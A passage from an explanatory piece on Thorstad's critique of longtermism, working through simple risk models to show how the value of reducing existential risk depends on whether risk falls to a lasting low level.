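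More optimistic assumptions about the value of later centuries raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. At 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number. If value does not grow, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of *v*.

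The case for reducing risk can hold even without the astronomical figures. In the constant-risk model, with 10 billion lives per century and *r* = 0.2, survival is worth 50 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate, $100 then saves about 0.05 of a life, twice the figure for bednets. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% instead of 0.1%, $100 would save five lives, most of them after this century. Thorstad himself allows that the work may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

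The disagreement is mainly about whether existential risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad thinks this hope is too vague to justify expecting such a large drop. He argues that even if a country with 5% of the world's population came to care equally about everyone alive, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is far less than the argument requires.

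Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so they should eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but replies that the largest supposed risks come from technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could send one towards Earth. This complicates Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid example, where part of the benefit comes from deflection. Countries may also spend too little on safety because each would prefer the others to pay.

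Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the risks. This is a large gap because AI is the longtermists' strongest example in this dispute. Even AI rule that is hard to overthrow can last no longer than the civilisation it governs, so the model still applies. But if the AI also removed most other risks, *s* could become very small and the stakes would be enormous again.

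*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, draws on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's point that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will or won't survive for a billion years. By the two formulas, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to 0.0001 after this century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%, should value the ten-percent cut at about 2.1*v*, roughly twenty times its value under constant risk. If the chance of a fall is 10%, the value is about 20*v*. To keep the value of risk reduction close to *fv*, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is very improbable, not just that the arguments for it are weak.
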